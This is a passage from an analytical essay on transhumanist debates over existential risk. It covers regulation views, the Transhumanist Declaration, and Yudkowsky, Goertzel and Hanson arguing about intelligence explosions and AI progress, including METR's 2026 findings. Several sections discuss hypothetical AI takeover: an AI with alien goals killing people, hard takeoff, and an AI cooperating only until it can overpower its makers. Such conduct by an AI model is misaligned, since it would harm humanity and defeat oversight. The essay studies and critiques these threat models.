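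More conceded much of this in a comment under Wood's post. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought the list mostly suited the particular AI doom scenario he was answering, but he agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

They disagreed more about regulation. Wood wanted regulators to tolerate errors that cause local harm, because people learn from them, and to be much stricter where an error could cause global ruin. More denied that he opposed all caution. He wanted courts to hold the makers and users of AI liable for damage, along with product recalls and compulsory accountability through insurance and contract law. He pointed out that these measures would slow development. He feared a central department of AI. He argued that agencies respond to their own incentives and to the industries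 they regulate, and cited the US nuclear regulator as a classic failure.

More may be right about agencies, but liability has a gap where Wood drew his line. The prospect of paying damages makes companies careful about accidents they can afford. After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages, and even a catastrophe that killed a few million people would bankrupt the company long before it had paid in full. Liability could still help indirectly by punishing smaller failures, if those come first.

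More met Yudkowsky again in January 2026, in an online debate with Anders Sandberg and the designer Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI could help. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Other participants preferred layers of imperfect safeguards to his demand for near-certainty.

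More's argument about ageing is Bostrom's person-affecting argument without the model, and it depends on AI curing ageing fairly soon. But in Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More is sceptical that current AI designs will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, a pause of a few years would lead to fewer deaths than his argument in the debate implies. It would also prevent less danger, because the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears would be further off too.

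### Hughes's case for regulation

James Hughes agreed with More that people should be free to enhance themselves, but wanted government to play a much larger role. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued for what he then called democratic transhumanism. Its supporters, who now call themselves technoprogressives, want emerging technologies to be publicly regulated and available to everyone. A safe enhancement that only the rich could buy would not meet their standards.

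Hughes began his 2007 chapter on global regulation by agreeing with Joy about the danger. He wrote that the apocalyptic threats were "very real and warrant dramatic action", and that even a slight chance of so large a catastrophe deserved attention. In one of his examples, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected.

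He nevertheless thought Joy's relinquishment could not work. The same technologies cure diseases and produce energy, so governments would not give them up, just as they had never given up nuclear technology. Like Kurzweil, he thought a ban would cripple defence, for instance by stopping work on vaccines against smallpox, anthrax and Ebola.

New technology might also protect people from natural dangers such as epidemics, asteroids and rapid climate change, and anti-ageing research might save billions of lives this century. Hughes suggested that, over several decades, renouncing technology "may be more existentially risky than technological progress". He offered this as a possibility "at the margins of prediction" and gave no figures. The argument is plausible for biotechnology, since natural epidemics are frequent. It is weak for asteroids, because the chance of a civilisation-ending impact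 in any one century is tiny and telescopes are a much safer precaution than molecular assemblers.

Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He took up the biologist George Church's proposal that every machine for making DNA should carry an electronic locator, be designed not to make dangerous pathogens and appear on an international register. Satellites would monitor for runaway nanomachines, as Freitas had recommended, and the networks that fight computer viruses would monitor for self-willed AI. Authorities would review some research before publication.

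Governments would also have to pay for defences, because there is little profit in preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. The US government had offered billions of dollars for vaccines against biological weapons, but drug companies had stayed away because they expected too few buyers. Hughes proposed taxing companies that profit from risky technologies to fund research into safer designs and protective measures.

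More and Hughes both take into account the harm of giving up technology, but they disagree about when to act. More would put proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, while Hughes wanted the agencies in place "before the threats emerge". Hughes has the stronger position on extinction because, as Bostrom argued, nobody would survive to learn from it.

Hughes's difficulty is getting governments to agree. He conceded that states and companies refuse to open their laboratories, that inspectors can be deceived, and that dangerous biological work can be done in very small buildings. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the United States rejected a plan to add them in 2001. (Hughes writes that the United States left the convention itself, but it remained a member.) He acknowledged that powerful international agencies might sound as quixotic as Joy's bans, but answered that people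 had failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, and that "we really have no other choice".

His plan is less open to the objection raised against Joy's. Kurzweil warned that a ban may leave the technology to the people who evade it, but if a few people evade inspection, everyone else still has vaccines and trained biologists. States also have more reason to join a scheme that lets them keep the technology's benefits. One obstacle has shrunk since Hughes wrote. He thought that AI research needed no recognisable facility, but developers now train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, which is why Yudkowsky can propose a treaty about them.

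Hughes wanted both regulation and enhancement, and did not rank one above the other. He called for a movement strong enough to make companies and states put "global survival ahead of private and national interests", but those interests were profits, secrecy and sovereignty rather than enhancement. He thought good regulation would protect anti-ageing research, among other things.

### What the association endorsed

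The World Transhumanist Association took a similar position in its Transhumanist Declaration. A group that included Bostrom, Pearce, More and Sandberg drafted the first version in 1998. It warned of two possible tragedies. People might lose the benefits of technology through technophobia and needless prohibitions, or intelligent life might go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The members kept both warnings when they revised the text in 2002.

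The 2009 version gives risk more space. It warns of realistic scenarios in which people lose most or all of what they value, and it adopts Bostrom's term, existential risk. It calls for heavy funding for four "urgent priorities": reducing existential risks, preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom. Existential risk is listed first, but the wording doesn't rank it above the other three, whereas maxipok would. Improving human foresight and wisdom is arguably a form of enhancement.

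Hughes surveyed the members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. The 760 people who answered in 2007 were about 15% of a membership of roughly 5,000, so they may not have been typical. Hughes reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012) that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one across the surveys, and that 16% called themselves technoprogressive in 2007.

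Almost a third of the transhumanists surveyed expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, concluded in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to have dramatic and negative results. That conclusion reads a lot into the word "cataclysmic". Hughes cites the same survey as finding that only a minority of transhumanists expect a Singularity by 2050. Some respondents may therefore have taken the question to be about the Singularity, which many of them would have welcomed.

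Reynolds had stronger evidence in another answer, in which only 46% of respondents said they believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. The bioethicist George Annas had warned that posthumans might enslave or slaughter ordinary people, or that ordinary people might attack them first. If Annas is right, enhancement is a source of catastrophic risk. Some of the other 54% may have been undecided, but fewer than half of the movement's own respondents were ready to reject his view. Neither Hughes nor Reynolds mentions a question that asked members to choose between enhancement and reducing existential risk, which would have been the most useful one here.

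### Humanity+ and the 2009 election

By 2009 the association had renamed itself Humanity+. Hughes describes its work as bringing transhumanism into the mainstream and connecting it to current scientific debates. Specialised work on catastrophe took place mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute. People moved easily between these groups. Bostrom and Hughes had founded the IEET in 2005. It became the main home of technoprogressive writers, who argued for public research, safety rules and enhancement through universal health care.

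Hughes writes that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board. By his account, they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, who promoted self-governing cities at sea, and then came to dominate the movement with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Hughes was a leader of the left wing and had earlier been the association's executive director, so his account comes from the losing side. He gives no vote totals and does not report what the winners wanted. They could describe the same events as an ordinary election in which members preferred other candidates.

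Hughes's own survey makes a takeover harder to explain, because two years earlier the left had a large majority. Either few left-wing members voted or many did not vote along political lines. Hughes also notes that the financial crisis had strained the alliance between the two wings.

The quarrel Hughes describes was mostly about markets and government, so the election was not a victory for enhancement over caution, or the reverse. The Singularitarians included both Kurzweil's optimists and people at the Singularity Institute who feared that AI would kill everyone. By Hughes's account, Thiel was the main backer of both the Singularity Institute and the Methuselah Foundation, which funds anti-ageing research.

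### Was the concern about risk a strategy?

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a less charitable account of why transhumanists talked so much about extinction. In *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), she argues that they had an image problem because outsiders associated them with radical libertarianism and boundless optimism. Some responded by presenting their projects as humanitarian. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would add more years of healthy life than feeding the starving. In Gleiberman's view, warning about existential risk worked better, because admitting the dangers first protected transhumanists from criticism while they continued to promote the same technologies. She calls this tactic inoculation. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with each donation, then brought their programme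 into philanthropy and government.

Her best evidence of intent is a 2002 strategy document in which Hughes advised transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. This was certainly a plan to become respectable, but the passages she quotes are about safe products and fair access, the ordinary business of a drug regulator, rather than extinction. Bostrom had already made his case about extinction, to a Foresight Institute audience that needed little persuading that technology was respectable.

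Private letters or minutes could show whether leaders raised the subject of risk as a tactic, for its effect on outsiders. Without such records, one could look at what they did when caution required sacrifices. The Future of Humanity Institute wound down its enhancement research, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the technology he once hoped to build. Thomas (2024) argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that finding the dangers greater than the benefits would seem to contravene transhumanist ideology. Yudkowsky has reached that conclusion about superintelligence as developers now build it, and his proposal is hard to explain as publicity for AI.

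Bostrom fits her account better. He has said that never developing machine superintelligence would be a tragedy, and his 2026 paper favours reaching the capability quickly. But he has been open about wanting the technology since 2002, so nobody had to introduce that goal covertly.

Gleiberman is more persuasive about effects than about motives, because people who sincerely fear a technology can still speed it up by drawing money and talent to it. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in the name of safety, and she argues that OpenAI's products then set off a race to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $8 million for research on rejuvenation through blood dilution.

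## Disagreement over AI as the leading risk: Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Hanson

In 2005 Yudkowsky told More that the proactionary principle suited someone who could never really be hurt, which could also have described his younger self. As a teenager in the 1990s he wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In a 2008 blog post, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs his 1997 argument that he should build a superintelligence at full speed. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility cannot affect what anyone should do. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, and people need a superintelligence to find it for them. According to this argument, anyone who objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity had to believe either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right.

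The argument fails because a machine could understand human morality perfectly and have no more reason to follow it than a historian of the Aztecs has to perform sacrifices. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it.

Yudkowsky had also thought it safer to build superintelligence quickly. He feared that people would have nanotechnological weapons before they had a superintelligence to protect them, and many people were dying in the meantime. His early wish for speed was therefore already a policy on existential risk, based on the belief that AI was the solution to the danger from nanotechnology.

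Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build the AI. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features that would make such a mind benevolent and the ways its psychology might differ from a human's. He used the term Friendly AI for a superhuman AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humans. He now saw that someone would have to design the benevolence, but he did not slow down. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another 2008 post, he recalls still believing that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too smart to go wrong. Late in 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals, concluded that they would have killed everyone, and decided not to build anything until he knew it was safe. He wrote this account six years later and admits that he does not trust his memory and finds his old writings too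 painful to reread, so the change may have been less sudden.

### Why safety had to come before speed

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the mature version of his argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and argued that a very capable mind could have almost any goal. An AI with an unsuitable goal could kill people without hating them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. It would also think much faster than people do and, with molecular nanotechnology, could act before anyone had decided how to respond.

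Yudkowsky thought people might not have time to notice the problem while the AI was still weak, because of what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises Good's idea that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

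Yudkowsky's chapter compares this process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to k more. If k is below 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k).

With k at 0.9994, progress stops after about 1,667 improvements, but with k at 1.0006, the figure for Fermi's reactor, there is no limit. Researchers could therefore work for years with an AI just below the threshold and get little warning of what would happen just above it. But k need not stay constant. Fermi's reactor had plenty of uranium, while an AI might use up the easy improvements first and then need more computers, which have to be manufactured. Most of the later disagreement about speed is over whether k would stay above 1.

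If Yudkowsky is right that values have to be designed and that nobody may get a second attempt, safety has to come first, even if that means a long delay. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that this approach was itself risky. He thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss something important. Solving it would also take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a less careful project would finish first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That answers the suggestion that Yudkowsky should hurry, but it gives him no way to stop anyone else from building powerful AI first.

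Hughes raised a different worry in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which compared hopes and fears about technology with older religious beliefs about the end of the world. According to *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), a blog post about the chapter, he warned against four habits of mind, including "exclusive messianism", the belief that only a chosen few can save everyone. The Singularity Institute's original plan closely fits that description, since a small group would build the first superintelligence, which would then protect the rest of humanity with or without their consent.

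Yudkowsky's temperament, even if messianic, has no bearing on whether a capable machine can have bad goals, and Hughes himself wanted readers to separate sound assessments of risk from the psychology that comes with them. The charge of messianism is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's original remedy than to his forecast, because even a well-designed AI would have given a few unelected programmers enormous power. He has since dropped that remedy and now wants a treaty, which would depend on governments and is much closer to what Hughes had proposed for other dangerous technologies.

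### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was trying to build the kind of machine that Yudkowsky feared. He works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company Novamente funded the launch of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. By 2010 the institute had dropped OpenCog, and the institute's supporters were telling him that they hoped his work would fail so that he didn't kill everybody.

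He answered them in a 2010 essay on the IEET website. What he called the institute's Scary Idea was the claim that advanced AGI would very probably end the human race unless its designers could prove beforehand that it was safe. He agreed that AGI might cause extinction, but denied that this was likely. Since he could not find the argument for the stronger claim written down anywhere, he assembled it from four premises:

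- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, in a "hard takeoff" that people could not stop.
- A hard takeoff is very likely to end badly unless it starts from a design with proven safety.

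Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, although he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring some empathy with it. The premise adds little to the argument, since nobody picks minds at random. He thought human values were robust, because they had already changed a great deal over history and taken many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that level. He thought nobody could yet estimate the odds that the fourth premise was true.

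Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Physicists revise their theories, so a proof about a machine in the physical world might rest on a mistake. Nobody knows how to turn everyday ideas of safety into a precise mathematical goal. His own design for a provably safe AGI, called GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to build. If he was right, requiring a proof of safety before building AGI would in practice prohibit building it.

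Goertzel preferred to learn from weak systems. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics and thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people misusing early systems than about a hard takeoff. He also considered the people who would die without AGI of diseases it might cure. When a commenter compared building AGI without certain safety to committing the Holocaust, Goertzel retorted that refusing to build it would be "killing my grandma".

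Much of this has held up. Researchers have learned a great deal about how AI systems behave by building and testing them, and Yudkowsky no longer expects a solution on paper either. But he draws the opposite conclusion from the failure of theory, that nobody should build systems strong enough to be dangerous. He thinks experiments on weaker systems will not show how stronger ones behave, because a system that cannot overpower its makers never has to choose whether to do so.

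Goertzel's plan also has a gap. It allows for humanity to look at the evidence and perhaps decide to pause, yet he insists in the same essay that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right about that, developers would carry on even if the early experiments revealed a fatal problem. The distinction between possible and likely is a fair point against people who were sure of doom, but Bostrom had already argued that even a 1% chance of extinction deserves serious attention.

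The two camps still wanted much the same future. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) by listing points of agreement, including that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, and that people can enhance themselves by merging with technology. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long reply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Goertzel repeated that they tended to show the worst case was possible and then discuss it as if it were probable. He still considers the risk of extinction from AI low.

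### Hanson's economics

Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years in AI research, agreed with Yudkowsky that the future might arrive suddenly but disagreed about who would be in charge of it. He first set out his view in the Extropians' magazine, in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He supposed that writing an intelligent program from scratch would be very hard, and that people might therefore copy intelligence before they understood it. They would scan a brain, model each small part and its connections, and run the model on a computer, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. Hanson called the result an upload.

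Because uploads are software, they can multiply as fast as factories can make computers for them. Hanson imagined a contract lawyer willing to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She or her investors would keep making copies until the wage for contract lawyers fell to her minimum, and most contract lawyers would then be copies of her. The same would happen in other trades. Over time, the uploads willing to work hardest for the lowest pay would outnumber everyone else, and competition would shape their values accordingly.

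Total wealth would still rise, and Hanson thought almost everyone could gain. Ordinary people would lose their wages, but those with investments could live on them. If politicians had to do something, he advised them to tax uploads and compensate the losers, though he noted that political systems often fail to find such bargains.

Hanson took several dangers seriously in the essay. Pirates might steal an upload and torture millions of copies into working as slaves. A sudden transition could cause wars and social breakdown. Uploads might also revolt, and Hanson thought the best protection was to let them live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else. He observed that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. In a footnote he applied this argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt, but it is much weaker there because an upload begins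 with a human being's attachments, while an AI with unrelated goals might cooperate only for as long as it needed to.

Hanson's advice on timing was the reverse of Yudkowsky's, and he wanted to speed up research on uploads. He argued that if governments delayed uploading, computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first uploads could immediately run very fast and in huge numbers. The transition would be more sudden and the early winners would gain more. He didn't think delay was always harmful, though. If nanotechnology arrived later, the transition to it would probably be gentler, because ordinary manufacturing would have caught up. This position is close to Bostrom's differential technological development.

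In 2008 the two men argued at length on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, and the institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" stood for the sound of an AI taking off. Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change from the brains of our ape ancestors had given one species control of the planet, even though evolution, unlike an AI, could not redesign its own methods. He thought a few deep insights might be enough to put one project far ahead of the rest of the world.

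Hanson looked at economic history instead. Most growth comes from many small innovations, which people in different places discover, copy and sell to each other. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world. He expected AI to develop the same way, with each project buying most of its tools and knowledge from others, so a team trying to invent everything alone would fall behind. He accepted that the whole economy might one day double in weeks or months.

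Yudkowsky and Hanson could therefore agree that growth will be explosive and still disagree about what to do. If one project can get far ahead of all the others, the values its designers give the AI will determine the future, and Friendly AI deserves priority over nearly everything else. If many AIs and firms advance together, then laws, property rights and the distribution of wealth matter more. Yudkowsky's comparison with apes is a real problem for Hanson, because apes did not get a share of human growth by trading with us. But software companies can sell the intelligence they develop, which early humans could not do.

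### What the evidence on speed settles

Hanson was wrong about the order of events, since AI systems were writing software long before anyone could upload a human brain. He also expected human-level AI to take much longer. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human abilities in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way and had noticed no acceleration. At a constant rate, reaching human abilities would take 200 to 400 years. In recent years he has written less about AI than about the danger that cultures drift into habits that cannot sustain them, such as having very few children.

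METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

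This supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI can speed up its own development, but it does not show that the process will run away. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute and better methods had contributed equally to progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Improving methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allowed a range of four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

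Cotra found this alarming and warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, if ten times the labour only doubles the pace, an isolated AI cannot reach superintelligence over a weekend just by thinking. It needs experiments, which require chips and electricity from the wider economy, roughly as Hanson would have expected.

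Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but thinks it "could still go either way". The evidence counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps when computing power is short. It does not test the more moderate view that the shortage will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though without much confidence, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate.

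A study of one company cannot show whether one project could take over, but Anthropic's reason for the redactions is suggestive. It wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs could help its rivals, the innovations do spread easily, as Hanson argued. But the leading company is also trying to stop them from spreading, and its best research tools may be models that nobody else can buy.

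Goertzel can fairly say that AI took years to reach this point and gave researchers many early systems to study. He expected a hard takeoff only after an AGI had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent human, and acceleration on well-defined tasks does not refute that. METR's figures measure speed, so they have no bearing on his more important disagreement with Yudkowsky, over whether a superhuman AI without proven safety would respect human life. But the acceleration does leave less time to settle that question by studying early systems, as Goertzel proposed.

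### Enhancement as a way out

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, now want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, as they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They also want people to become more intelligent. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, in the book's online supplement, calls this "one of the most hopeful strategies available". Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its designers intend.

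They want enhancement to produce better researchers, and do not expect enhanced people to compete with a superintelligence. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares the hope of keeping pace to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that alignment is probably soluble, but that someone's belief that they have solved it is currently little evidence that they have. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might recognise their own errors, and might also be better at designing treaties. Yudkowsky has summed up his advice to humanity as "back off and augment".

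He has liked the idea for a long time. In December 2002, around the time he decided to stop, he wrote that he would gladly give his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend and a way around the US drug regulator. He stayed with AI because nobody offered the money and computers kept improving. So his view of enhancement has changed less than his view of what people should do about AI in the meantime.

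The difficulty is time, since a child born tomorrow with improved genes would need 20 years or more to become a researcher, and Yudkowsky admits that raising adults' intelligence by gene therapy is a long shot. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a defence of human intelligence amplification, notes that his proposal assumes someone has already delayed AGI, even if the delay is unstable. Given METR's findings, enhancement without a halt looks far too slow. At the death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year halt, though nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence would have saved.

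Enhancement research might also speed up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that discoveries about how the brain stores knowledge could help AI developers before anyone can use them to enhance a brain. This is one reason they say enhancement is no substitute for halting AI development.

Critics also object on moral grounds. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* links the programme to the eugenics movement. Transhumanists usually answer that they want individuals to choose, whereas eugenicists relied on coercion. That answer is harder to defend when the purpose of enhancement is to save the species by a deadline, because a government that believed in the deadline would have a strong reason to pressure parents to take part.
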